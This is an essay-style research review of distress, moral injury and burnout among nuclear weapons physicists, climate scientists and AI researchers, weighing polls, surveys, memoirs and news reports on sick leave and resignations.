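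Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers of the Szilard petition into "important" and "not important" and recorded when many of them had left. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks the officials meant to retaliate. Kirstein found evidence of continued surveillance, but none of a purge.

### The Chicago poll

Compton also had his staff polled in July 1945. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes on five ways of using the bomb.

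| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use it in whatever way would be most effective militarily, to end the war quickly with the fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then offer another chance to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
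| Demonstrate it publicly, but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The result doesn't show clearly what the largest group wanted. Kirstein notes that "military demonstration" could mean a limited strike on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing both military and civilian targets. The ballot did not define "full use" either. A chemist who pictured an attack on an isolated naval base could have voted the same way as one who pictured destroying a city and then pausing.

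This let people add up the figures as they liked. Nichols combined the top two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News and World Report* combined the second and third rows in 1960 and found that 72% wanted a demonstration before full use. Gizmodo gives a total of 87% by counting everyone who accepted military use at some stage. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, says that over 80% favoured a demonstration, which fits the sum of the three middle rows. All of these sums are correct, but the only fairly clear finding is that 19 of the 150 voters, about 13%, rejected any military use in the war.

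The sample also has problems. Daniels left out two units and asked section chiefs to show the questions to "some of the members" of their groups, so supervisors chose who saw the ballot. About two thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. Even a perfect poll of this kind would be weak evidence about distress, because a person could vote for the first option with regret, or for a demonstration on purely diplomatic grounds.

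Nichols sent the figures to Groves on 25 July and wrote in an accompanying letter that the scientists' papers generally supported the existing plans. Compton and Daniels published the figures in 1948.

### Five lives after Hiroshima

The harm became real in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The best-known physicists responded in very different ways, and several changed their minds or held two views at once.

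Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, stayed after Germany was defeated. Some 35 years later, in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said he could not understand why he had not walked away then. He added that the idea was not in the air and that he knew of nobody who had left at that time. Rotblat had left less than five months before Germany surrendered, but security officers had made sure that his colleagues did not hear why. After the war Wilson gave up his security clearance and refused to work on weapons again. Of the five, he best fits the definition of moral injury, since he blamed himself for decades for a particular omission. A clinician might not have considered him ill, however, and he had a very successful career.

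Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, is the most famous case of remorse. In October 1945 he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, and he wrote in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) that physicists had "known sin". But in 1960 he told reporters in Japan that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success, and he had advised using it on a city. He seems to have regretted what the bomb did while remaining proud of building it.

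Oppenheimer's later unhappiness is also hard to trace to the bomb alone. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after a humiliating hearing about his loyalty and past communist associations, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser. (The US government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.) Such treatment might well have embittered someone who had never worked on the bomb.

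Hans Bethe went further than Oppenheimer in acting against his own judgment. He had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb. In February 1950, he and eleven other physicists asked the United States to promise never to use it first. After the Korean War began and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, Bethe helped develop the bomb. He later said he still felt he had done the wrong thing. Nobody had forced him, so his regret was not moral distress in Jameton's sense. In 1995, aged about 88, he called on scientists in every country to stop working on new nuclear weapons.

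Teller had pressed for the hydrogen bomb for years, and said into old age that he did not regret his work on nuclear weapons. He feared Soviet power more than he feared the weapon. But in July 1945 he wrote to Szilard that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience", while declining to help with Szilard's petition. He later said he regretted letting Oppenheimer talk him out of circulating it at Los Alamos. Gest reports that the historian Martin Sherwin doubted this, since there is evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along. If Sherwin is right, Teller remembered a disagreement that had not taken place, and other physicists' memories of 1945 may be no more reliable.

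Andrei Sakharov changed more gradually. He helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, believing that the world would be safer if both sides had one. His doubts grew out of the tests, one of which killed a soldier and a two-year-old girl in 1955. At the banquet afterwards, Sakharov toasted the hope that such bombs would explode only over test sites, never over cities. A marshal replied with a crude joke to the effect that scientists should build the weapons and leave their use to others. Sakharov also calculated that fallout would eventually kill about 10,000 people for each megaton exploded in the atmosphere. He tried from inside the program to stop particular tests, but failed. After his 1968 essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, the authorities barred him from secret work, and in 1980 they exiled him to Gorky for almost seven years.

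Sakharov was troubled by deaths he could calculate, as well as by a war that might never come. An AI researcher who believes there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe usually has no comparable death toll to calculate.

Feynman, by contrast, was troubled by the future. In a memoir, he recalled sitting in a New York restaurant soon after the war and working out how far the damage from a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would reach. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were mad, because he believed everything would soon be destroyed. Writing about forty years later, he was glad they had gone ahead.

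Several physicists changed fields. Rotblat moved into medical physics, where he was confident his research would do good, and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from rival countries discuss nuclear weapons. He called the Manhattan Project a traumatic experience, but admitted he could not guarantee he would behave differently if it happened again. Szilard moved into biology and wrote a comic story in which the Russians occupy New York and try him as a war criminal for his part in Hiroshima. He offers his petition in his defence, and the prosecutor has it struck from the record because he sent it through official channels.

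### The people who wrote no memoirs

These men are a poor sample of the people who built the bomb. Publishers and film-makers wanted to hear from the famous and the troubled, and a chemist who was proud of his war work and then spent thirty years at an oil company had little reason to write about it. Motives varied even among those who cared enough to sign Szilard's petition. By his account, some signers favoured using the bomb early because they thought that keeping it hidden would make other nations distrust the United States.

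There are also reasons to suspect error in the other direction. The project kept dissent secret, and the government rewarded pride in the work. Gest, for example, received a certificate, dated the day Hiroshima was bombed, thanking him for helping to bring the war to a successful end. If Litz and colleagues are right that shame makes people hide, some of the worst affected may have said nothing.

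Surveys could have helped show whether the physicists felt guilty, and the techniques existed. In the late 1940s an association of former bomb scientists in Chicago commissioned a national polling organisation to study their profession, but *Time* reported it as a survey of how scientists felt about government jobs. At Los Alamos, meetings on the social implications of the work grew from a handful of people to about 500, according to *Co-operation or Chaos?*, an account from 1946. That attendance shows widespread concern, at least by the end, but not necessarily guilt.

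The best evidence on ordinary weapons scientists comes from a later generation. Hugh Gusterson, a British anthropologist and former anti-nuclear activist, became curious about them after he debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and found he liked him, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). Gusterson began fieldwork in Livermore in the late 1980s and published the results as *Nuclear Rites* in 1996.

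Gusterson told Helen Caldicott, an anti-nuclear campaigner who interviewed him in 2008, that he had lived in three houses with people from the laboratory, gone to a different church each Sunday, and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. Secrecy kept him from watching the classified work, so *Nuclear Rites* rests more on interviews than on participant observation, as Yee (1998) points out in a review of the book. Gusterson also printed fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people he studied, including laboratory staff and activists, which gave them a chance to object.

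Gusterson had expected to find conservatives who feared communism. He met some, but he also met Democrats who had marched for civil rights or against the Vietnam War. About three quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians, and most saw little conflict between their faith and their work. One said he could never work on conventional weapons, because that would be immoral, but he was comfortable with nuclear weapons because he was sure nobody would ever use them.

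That confidence came from the theory of deterrence, which holds that neither side will attack if both can destroy each other. *At Peace With The Bomb*, written by an insider, reports that most staff at the weapons laboratories thought deterrence was enough to justify their careers. It also mentions the high pay and job security. Livermore is an imperfect comparison for AI labs because its scientists knew the weapons could kill millions but thought that building them made this less likely. Someone like Mara, who thinks her own lab's work may cause the disaster, does not have that comfort unless she believes a rival would cause a worse one.

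Secrecy also helped, because designers who could discuss their work only with one another would seldom hear anyone question its purpose. New recruits waited for a security clearance, which Gusterson treated as a rite of passage into a closed community. After that they could not discuss their work at home, though their families and churches knew roughly what the laboratory did. Wives described themselves as "science widows" during the months before a test.

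Nuclear tests set the schedule for the designers' work. They competed to get an idea accepted, and those who succeeded might work seventy or eighty hours a week as the test approached, sometimes sleeping in their offices. They watched instrument needles flicker in a control room in Nevada while the bomb exploded underground. Many felt let down afterwards. In Gusterson's interpretation, controlling something terrifying and seeing it behave as predicted gave them a sense of mastery over nuclear weapons in general. This is a bold interpretation, because a test that confirms the physics provides little evidence about whether governments will stay calm in a crisis.

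Language may have helped too. In Gusterson's account, the scientists said "device" instead of "bomb" and "collateral damage" instead of "killing people," which psychologists might class as moral disengagement. They often used metaphors of birth, and when he asked why, they told him that people describe any creative work that way.

Gusterson did not measure burnout, though the hours and the letdown seem likely to cause it. The loss he described most clearly came after the United States stopped testing in 1992. It caused the designers some pain and bitterness, and he told MIT News that their greatest fear was that they would disappear as a community.

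### Numbness or conviction

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton explained this kind of calm differently. He interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in the 1960s, and many said they had stopped feeling anything amid the dead and injured. He called this psychic numbing, and later extended the idea to people facing a future danger. According to Truthdig's *The Climate Swerve*, numbing can prevent people from feeling appropriate emotions about threats and disasters.

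Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen applied it to weapons scientists and strategists in *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990). According to First Things' *The Counterculture's New Mind*, they compared how these professionals became numb to the consequences of their work with how doctors and scientists in Nazi Germany refused to see the horror of theirs.

Bethe disagreed with *The Genocidal Mentality* in a review. According to a summary of the review (Bethe, 1990), he thought politics had probably mattered more than psychology. In his view, physicists had built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany and the hydrogen bomb because they feared Russia. Bethe was defending people like himself, but the documents of 1945 support him about Germany. Fear of a German bomb is a strong feeling, so it is odd to describe the people who acted on it as numb. Lifton's idea of numbing better fits the later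 months at Los Alamos, when Feynman forgot to ask himself why he was still there.

Gusterson and Lifton explain the scientists' calm differently. If the scientists are numb, as Lifton thought, they have suppressed a horror that might return when they retire or resign. Gusterson thought that the laboratory trained people's emotions instead of merely suppressing them. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, he wrote that it "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". If he is right, there may be no suppressed horror to return. The two explanations can overlap, and Gusterson himself told Caldicott that the birth metaphors could be a form of denial.

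A third possibility is that many people did not think about it much. The same passages quote Donald King, a former Livermore administrator who joined the anti-nuclear movement. He believed most employees had taken their jobs because they needed work and the pay was good, and had given little thought to the morality of it. King had left in protest, so he may have underestimated the colleagues who stayed, and the man who refused to work on conventional weapons had certainly thought about it.

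Gusterson has better evidence than Lifton of how staff saw their work, because he spent years among them and they could dispute his interpretations. But he mostly met people who had chosen the job and kept it, and people it distressed might have turned it down or left before he arrived. The weakness in Lifton's account is that calm people count as evidence for it, but distressed people do not count against it. Following the same scientists from recruitment into retirement would have tested both accounts, but nobody did this at Livermore while the designers were still testing bombs.

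## What does studying a coming catastrophe do to climate scientists?

Climate scientists also expect what they study to cause enormous harm, and unlike the physicists who built the bomb, many of them have answered surveys about how this affects them. Psychologists call anxiety, grief, anger or hopelessness about environmental damage "ecological distress". They do not class it as a mental disorder, mainly because people who feel it are often judging a real threat accurately.

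*A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) searched five databases for research on eco-distress among climate scientists. From 2,676 references, it kept 21 publications. Only seven contained original data, and only seven discussed how scientists felt about climate change. Others included editorials, personal essays and a study of readers' comments in the *Daily Mail*. Calabria and Marks did not grade the studies for quality, which scoping reviews often skip because their purpose is to map a new field. The review is useful for learning what kinds of experience scientists describe, but it can't reliably show how common those experiences are.

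### Letters and interviews

Three papers in the review analysed the same collection of letters, in which climate scientists described their feelings about climate change. In 43 of the letters, the psychologist Susan Clayton counted 13 mentions of frustration, 11 each of concern and hopefulness, and nine of sadness. Another team counted 21 mentions of hope in 44 responses from the same project. The two analyses covered almost the same letters, so most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers classified them.

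Some scientists later wrote a second letter, in which they mentioned fear, anger and hope more often. Less of the hope was based on specific signs of progress, and more of it was a wish that things would improve. This may mean that distress grows over the years, but scientists who volunteer for a second letter may be unusually troubled, and the climate had changed in the meantime.

In a separate study, Renouf interviewed 16 climate scientists, most of whom had contributed to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Large parts of Australia were burning at the time, and some of the scientists spoke of anger, sadness and rage. Others had accepted that humanity had lost the fight against climate change, and one described finding "inner peace". Renouf wondered whether this was acceptance or just resignation.

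A questionnaire study of 215 Lithuanian climate experts separated feelings about consequences, such as worry and regret, from moral feelings, such as contempt for other people's conduct and guilt and shame about one's own. Only the moral feelings could be signs of moral injury. But the experts included people from the social sciences and humanities as well as scientists who study the climate directly.

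According to Calabria and Marks, the things that made scientists feel worse included public attacks, misleading news coverage, fear for their children and grandchildren, and demands for a certainty that no science can provide. Scientists coped by joking, keeping work separate from home, and concentrating on what made the research interesting. Few tried to explore their feelings directly. Most preferred to work on solutions, and one wrote that the best treatment for climate grief was knowing that she had helped cut emissions or prepare people for the effects. This evidence comes largely from scientists' own accounts of what helped, so it cannot show whether these strategies work better than others.

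### The surveys of IPCC authors

In 2021 the journal *Nature* sent an anonymous survey to the 233 living scientists who wrote an IPCC report on the physical science of climate change. Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021), a reprint of *Nature*'s article, reports that 92 replied, about 40% of the group. Of these, 88% thought global warming was a crisis. According to Calabria and Marks, 61% had felt anxiety, grief or other distress because of it, though only 21% felt this frequently.

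The low response rate makes the 61% figure very uncertain. It represents about 56 people. If none of the scientists who didn't respond felt distressed, the true share would be 24%, and if all of them did, it would be 85%. Neither extreme is likely, but scientists with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. Two scientists wrote to *Nature* to object that the survey asked about opinions rather than science, which suggests that some others declined to respond on principle.

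About 41% of respondents said that climate change had affected their thinking about where to live, and 17% mentioned decisions about having children. Paola Arias, a Colombian climate scientist, had decided not to have children, partly because she did not trust governments to cope with what was coming. She told *Nature* that she no longer struggled much with the decision.

In 2024 Damian Carrington of *The Guardian* contacted 843 senior IPCC authors, and about 380 (45%) replied. Table.Media's *Survey* (2024) reports that only 6% of respondents thought the world could keep warming to 1.5°C, and Common Dreams reports that 77% expected at least 2.5°C by 2100. Carrington wrote that the experts' "personal anguish" had astonished him, and that many used words such as "hopeless", "broken" and "scared".

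The temperature figures are evidence of pessimism, which is different from distress. According to a *Nature* feature excerpted by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, most respondents felt distress and frustration at how the world was handling the crisis, though a person can be frustrated with governments and still sleep well. The most memorable evidence of anguish came from quotations, which journalists choose because they are striking. Social scientists writing in The Conversation approved of talking to experts in a crisis but called articles like these "problematic".

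### Distress and daily life

The most useful evidence on whether distress interferes with scientists' lives comes from Chile, which has had a long drought and severe fires. *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 249 researchers working on climate change, 58% natural scientists and 42% social scientists. They were given a definition of climate change anxiety, emotional distress about the expected effects of climate change, and then asked how often they felt it. About 47% answered "frequently" or "every day", and another 37% "sometimes".

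They then used an adapted version of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which measures trouble with sleep, concentration, work and family life. The average score was only 1.94, where 1 means "never" and 2 means "almost never". Answers to six of the statements show the contrast.

| Statement (shortened) | Never or almost never | Sometimes | Almost always or always |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It is difficult to sleep | 80.3% | 17.7% | 2.0% |
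| It is difficult to concentrate | 70.2% | 25.7% | 4.0% |
| My concerns interfere with my work or study | 69.4% | 26.9% | 3.6% |
| I can't manage my emotions about climate change | 71.5% | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Thinking about it makes me want to cry | 63.1% | 26.1% | 10.8% |
| My friends say I think about it too much | 54.6% | 27.3% | 18.1% |

Nearly half of these researchers were often distressed, but fewer than one in twenty said that it regularly disrupted their sleep, concentration or work. The statement about friends, which counts towards the score for impaired functioning, had the highest share of "almost always or always" answers. It is an odd measure of impairment for this group, since friends might say the same of anyone who studies climate change for a living. However, Sapiains and colleagues dropped a statement about being unable to work to one's potential because it resembled another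 one. That statement might have detected a loss of performance too small for people to describe as interference.

The survey cannot show how many of the researchers needed treatment. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) explains that climate anxiety is not a disorder, but that clinicians can consider it significant when the emotions become hard to control. By that standard, the most worrying result is that 10% of the researchers almost always felt unable to manage their emotions about climate change. A clinician would still need to check for other problems, because people with higher climate anxiety also tended to have higher general anxiety (a correlation of 0.47).

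None of the papers that Calabria and Marks reviewed specifically described mental health problems in climate scientists. This is weak reassurance, since few researchers had looked for them. Calabria and Marks suggest that future studies examine sleep, appetite and motivation.

People may also fail to notice some effects. *Climate change anxiety*, a 2026 editorial, describes a study in which people with higher climate anxiety did worse on tests of sustained attention, even after the researchers controlled for general anxiety and depression. The participants were not climate scientists, and people who struggle to control their attention may also struggle to stop worrying. But if the result applies to researchers, some could be working less well without knowing it.

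Individual scientists have described much more serious effects. Erika Berenguer, an Oxford ecologist who studies fire in the Amazon, told *Nature* that she first felt deep sadness in 2015, when fires destroyed about a million hectares of forest and she slept and woke in smoke. After a season of fieldwork in 2023, she developed blisters on her feet and then a stomach condition that needed treatment, which the article attributes to stress, though one case cannot prove the cause. Berenguer also pointed out that the risk forms she fills in before fieldwork cover only physical dangers, and that fieldwork insurance doesn't pay for psychotherapy.

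### Does more exposure to the science mean more distress?

In Chile, climate researchers with more than ten years in the field scored 1.70 on the anxiety scale, compared with 1.98 for those with less than two years. If distress simply built up over time, the more experienced group should have scored higher. The gap is small and may have little to do with experience, because older researchers were also less anxious and the comparison did not adjust for age. Sapiains and colleagues suggest that experienced researchers may have learned to cope, or that the generations may differ. Another possibility is that the most distressed researchers leave within a few years, so those who stay are less anxious on average.

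Climate researchers seem to worry slightly more about climate change than other academics do. *Wanting to be part of change but feeling overworked and disempowered* (Latter, Demski and Capstick, 2024) surveyed 1,853 researchers at UK universities. Those whose work involved climate change scored 4.21 out of 5 for worry about it, and the rest scored 3.92. People who were already worried may have chosen to study the climate, so the work may not have caused the difference. The survey did not measure distress or impairment.

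The kind of exposure may matter more than the amount. One of the scientists Renouf interviewed had thought about climate change for so long that it no longer felt as personal as it did to other people. That distance is probably easier to keep when studying graphs than when watching a forest burn. In Chile, social scientists were more anxious than natural scientists (2.07 compared with 1.85), though natural scientists presumably spend more time with physical data. Sapiains and colleagues suggest that natural scientists may be less shocked by the present upheaval in the Earth's climate because they learn about earlier ones during their training, or that they may just be less willing to admit to feeling bad.

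Evidence on the general public is also limited. Studies have found that learning about climate change can leave people stressed and depressed, but according to Grist, the IPCC did not find robust evidence of how widespread or severe these effects are. The available studies therefore do not show that more knowledge consistently leads to more distress.

### Why scientists hide what they feel

Sociologists use the term "emotional labour" for the effort of managing one's feelings to meet the demands of a job, as when a nurse stays calm in front of a frightened patient. *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain* (Head and Harada, 2017) applied the idea to interviews with 13 Australian climate scientists. The scientists emphasised how dispassionate they were, suppressed painful feelings, made jokes and switched off from work. They did so partly to protect themselves and their families, and partly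 because scientists are expected to be detached and climate change denial was influential in Australia.

These last two reasons both involve credibility. A scientist's authority depends on others believing that the evidence, not the scientist's wishes, determined the result. If a scientist is visibly frightened, opponents can easily dismiss the evidence without discussing it. In 2018, Nadine Andrews, a researcher at Lancaster University, wrote that bringing emotion into research reports threatens a scholar's status as credible and objective. The pressure to appear credible may lead scientists to understate alarming findings as well as their own fear.

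Scientists have good reason to expect ridicule. A *Daily Mail* reader called them "money grabbing", and one of Head and Harada's interviewees described the criticism as "relentless". Rotter (2026) mocked frightened scientists in a post on a sceptical blog, *A Statistical Evaluation of the Whining of Climate Scientists as Political Activists*, and questioned whether fear was "a sound foundation for professional conduct". Colleagues can also be a threat. According to *No one talks about it* (2024), academics see risks to their careers and credibility if they appear "radical" or "political".

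Scientists may overestimate how much the public minds them showing emotion. In Danish focus groups that Calabria and Marks describe, participants thought journalists needed to be neutral, but accepted emotion from scientists as long as it did not interfere with the research. Even a climate sceptic in one group said scientists could not avoid expressing worry, because they were human. Attitudes could be quite different in a country where climate science is more politically divisive.

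Head and Harada found that suppressing emotion helped the scientists keep working. This resembles the numbing that Lifton saw in weapons scientists, except that some climate scientists know they are doing it. One told Renouf they were amazed how much they could "put aside". Calabria and Marks warn that suppression takes effort and is associated with low mood in other groups, but they found little evidence on its long-term effects in climate scientists. One of Head and Harada's scientists said of the attacks that if they get you down, "then you are no longer a climate scientist", so interviews with people still in the job are likely to miss those for whom suppression failed.

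### Burnout and thoughts of leaving

Steentjes and Roberts (2024) argue in *Raising alarm bells for a struggling sector* that mental health is becoming a crisis among climate professionals, including scientists, charity workers, communicators and policy advisers. They emphasise guilt about taking part in a high-carbon society and the feeling that one's work makes no difference, and they want employers to create places where staff can talk about both. The paper is an opinion piece with no new data, so the strength of its claims depends on the studies it cites.

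The main source on burnout is Climate Critical's *The climate burnout report*, a 2023 study of people from 108 climate and environmental organisations, mainly in the United States. CleanTechnica's *Burnout Is Killing Climate Progress* (2025) says that 96% of them reported high or very high burnout. The researchers used a short version of an established burnout questionnaire, but they recruited people through their own relationships in a community that, in their words, "we know is hurting". Exhausted people had an obvious reason to take part, and the researchers call the study exploratory. The 96% is therefore not a credible estimate for climate professionals in general, and even less so for climate scientists.

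The report is more useful for the reasons people gave for burning out. Changemakr's *6 ways to combat burnout in your climate career* says that some thought they had burned out because they "couldn't 'move the needle'", and that they blamed political obstacles and restrictions on funding. Oxford Brookes University's *Sustainability practitioners overwhelmed by emotional toll of climate crisis* describes another survey, of 159 people working on sustainability, in which 62% said they had experienced burnout related to that work in the past year. They were not climate scientists either, and a person saying they have burned out is weaker evidence than a questionnaire score.

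Steentjes and Roberts, citing Latter and colleagues, write that two thirds of climate change academics in one study were thinking of leaving the sector completely because they felt unsupported. But Latter and colleagues report no such finding, and 65% of their participants did not work on climate change. They do mention a trade union survey in which 74% of researchers said they might leave the university sector by 2027, mainly because of workload, pay and insecure contracts.

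The two-thirds figure may come from a union survey too. City AM's *More than 50,000 British researchers are ready to leave academia* describes a survey of nearly 7,000 academics from every field, two thirds of whom planned to leave higher education within five years. If that is the source, the figure reflects discontent with British universities in general. Some climate scientists surely leave because the work is too painful, but this figure is not evidence of how many.

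### Being ignored, and being responsible

Calabria and Marks think moral injury may describe some of what climate scientists experience, though they advise caution because the data are limited. They base this on their interpretation of feelings such as contempt and shame, rather than on scores from a moral injury questionnaire. The argument about betrayal is fairly strong, because many scientists believe governments have ignored warnings they had a duty to act on, which fits Shay's definition of moral injury.

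Employers can provoke similar anger. In *Eco-Anxiety in Higher Education Professionals* (2025), university staff accused their institutions of greenwashing, and one described their employer's climate policy as "mostly hot air". Mara, whose lab broke its promise, would recognise that complaint, along with the years of reading bad news and the frustration of seeing people in power hear a warning and carry on. In these respects, climate scientists are probably a better guide to AI researchers than nurses or soldiers are.

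Climate scientists are a poorer guide to guilt. They do contribute to the harm in small ways, and Latter and colleagues cite a global survey in which climate researchers flew more than other researchers, despite being more concerned about the effects. But their flights add very little to emissions that would be enormous anyway, and their research helps people understand the danger. Many can truthfully tell themselves that their work is part of the solution, and they seem to rely on this comfort most. Mara can tell herself this only if she thinks her work makes AI safer overall. A safety researcher at an outside institute is closer to a climate scientist's position, while one inside a lab may wonder whether judging a model safe enough to release also helps the company build the next one.

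The great majority of climate researchers agree that people are warming the planet, and they can already measure the effects. AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, so those who fear one may face doubt from respected colleagues as well as from politicians and bloggers. This could make their distress lonelier, and it also gives them more reason to question whether the fear is accurate.

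Some climate scientists have proposed a moratorium on climate research, according to The Conversation. If the research stopped, the planet would keep warming and people would know less about it. Halting the training of frontier AI models, by contrast, would act directly on the suspected danger. An AI researcher who wants that halt but keeps training models therefore has a conflict that a climate modeller does not.

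## How common is distress among AI researchers, and is the danger its cause?

Figures on distress among AI researchers are scarce, and the most detailed come from a small survey that also included people in other fields. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, and his team surveyed people working on AI safety, other threats to humanity's survival, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers tackling such problems. The respondents were mostly between 25 and 45 and had typically worked in their field for less than ten years.

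Respondents chose the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median person chose six. In the podcast episode *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, the host, Rodriguez (2026), gives the percentages. The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job, 60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), difficulties with other people (28%) or fear of death (22%). About half (52%) said their difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

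Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez asked Greenberg whether the questionnaires might have missed something, and he answered that people can struggle badly without having either disorder. Similarly, many of the climate researchers in Chile were often distressed, but few said it regularly disrupted their lives. About 30% of them said that climate concerns interfered with their work at least sometimes, well below Greenberg's 52%. But the Chilean question was only about climate concerns, while Greenberg's respondents could count any psychological difficulty, including feeling like an impostor.

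The 59% for burnout is also hard to compare with other figures because it is the share who said they had some experience of burnout. Greenberg pointed out that this can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. A researcher who had one bad month three years ago could be included. The physicians in the studies of burnout and leaving mostly answered questionnaires about specific symptoms instead.

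### How far to trust the percentages

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez puts the sample at about 80. If Greenberg's team had picked 80 people at random, a result of 59% would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 70%. The interval would be 47% to 71% with 60 answers and 50% to 68% with 110.

However, these ranges account only for sampling error, and the respondents chose whether to take part. If burnt-out people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else because the subject mattered to them, a true rate of 42% would produce 59% in the survey. If they were half as likely to answer, perhaps because they had no energy for another form, a true rate of 74% would produce the same result. Both true rates are outside the 48% to 70% range. A survey of 8,000 volunteers would reduce the sampling error to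 about one point, but could still be wrong by fifteen points because of who chose to answer.

Anyone who had burnt out badly enough to leave the field probably missed the survey, because such surveys circulate on mailing lists and forums for people still in it. The percentages also combine AI safety researchers with campaigners against factory farming, so they are not an estimate for either group. They are even less informative about staff at frontier AI labs who work on making models more capable.

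An Effective Altruism Forum post about the survey includes an estimate of how much output the AI safety field loses to mental health problems. The writer got the estimate by asking Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, which put the loss at 6 to 7%, with an 80% interval from about 3% to 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's reasoning, but thought the real loss was probably larger. The estimate is a guess, because respondents reported how effective they felt and nobody compared this with the work they produced.

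### Reports of sick leave and burnout

The *Financial Times* reported on 22 September 2026 that the strain had become serious at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models from outside the companies. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we building a monster?"; Lee, 2026), a South Korean newspaper's account of the story, reports that several staff had taken leave or received professional counselling for psychological difficulties. Four unnamed people blamed the intensive testing before each new model's release and the speed at which AI was spreading and improving. Lee also mentions anxiety and exhaustion among AI developers, and the headline describes developers taking sick leave and resigning one after another.

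Sick leave is better evidence of impairment than a survey answer, because the person has stopped working. But "several" people could be a large or small share of the staff, and any large organisation has some employees on leave for their mental health at a given time. The unnamed sources may have known their colleagues well, or had their own quarrel with the institute. Their explanation is still useful because it gives two causes. Testing before a release is a heavy workload with a deadline, as in many jobs, whereas alarm at the pace of progress is closer to fear of the danger itself. The staff also don't build the models they test, so guilt about creating the danger is unlikely to explain much of their distress.

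Hieu Pham, an engineer who had worked at Google DeepMind and xAI, is the best-known individual case. He left OpenAI in late February 2026, after seven months there. *The AI Industry's Moment of Gloom, Doom, and Profit* (*Mother Jones*, 2026) reports that a few days earlier he had warned that people had "summoned an extremely powerful creature" that could grow faster than anyone could tame it. He then announced that he was burnt out and wrote, "All the mental health deteriorating that I used to scoff at is real". *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout* (Tuoi Tre News) reports that he was 34 and planned to seek treatment in Vietnam.

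Pham's farewell message is good evidence that he was unwell and that he blamed the intensity of the work, but it gives little reason to think the danger of AI contributed. In the passage quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenAI engineer quits, citing burnout*, he said he was proud of having helped create "extremely intelligent entities" that would improve people's lives, and that "the intensive work came with a price". He may have left out his fear to avoid embarrassing his former colleagues, or he may have held a frightening view of AI for some time without it making him ill.

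*Mother Jones* drew a much broader conclusion from Pham's departure and about a dozen other public resignations that month, writing that they suggested "existential terror has seized the AI industry". But a dozen people is a tiny fraction of an industry that employs many thousands, and they left for different reasons. In the same article, Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that AI companies have an incentive to make huge, sometimes apocalyptic claims about the technology because they need investors. Someone who has absorbed that way of talking might describe AI as a monster in public without being distressed about it.

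### Long hours, pressure and guilt about resting

Other people at frontier labs have also blamed the intensity of the work. After Pham's announcement, a Google researcher named Dabre replied that people at the frontier get paid a lot, but that the "enormous pressure to perform" takes an "insane toll", according to NDTV's *Indian Scientist At Google Speaks Out After OpenAI Techie Quits*. Hill (2024) had made a similar complaint earlier in *200Bn Weights of Responsibility*, an essay on the stress of working in AI. Hill attributed much of that stress to the boom that followed ChatGPT, which raised salaries and company valuations but also brought researchers new stresses.

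Lilian Weng's case in July 2026 is even harder to explain by fear of AI. Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced on a Tuesday that she was stepping down because stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reports that by Wednesday she was back at OpenAI, to work on using AI models to build better ones. Many people who worry about AI consider this some of the most dangerous work a lab can do, so someone leaving out of fear would be unlikely to choose it.

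Weng also wrote that she had felt guilty when she tried to rest while her colleagues were rushing to release a model. People can feel this kind of guilt in any busy job, without believing that a catastrophe is coming. Some of the 56% who reported guilt in Greenberg's survey may have meant something similar. Greenberg said in the interview that people in a community that admires hard work can end up competing over who wears themselves out the most. Rodriguez recognised this in herself. She liked to think she worked hard purely for the good she could do, but she also wanted her manager to notice.

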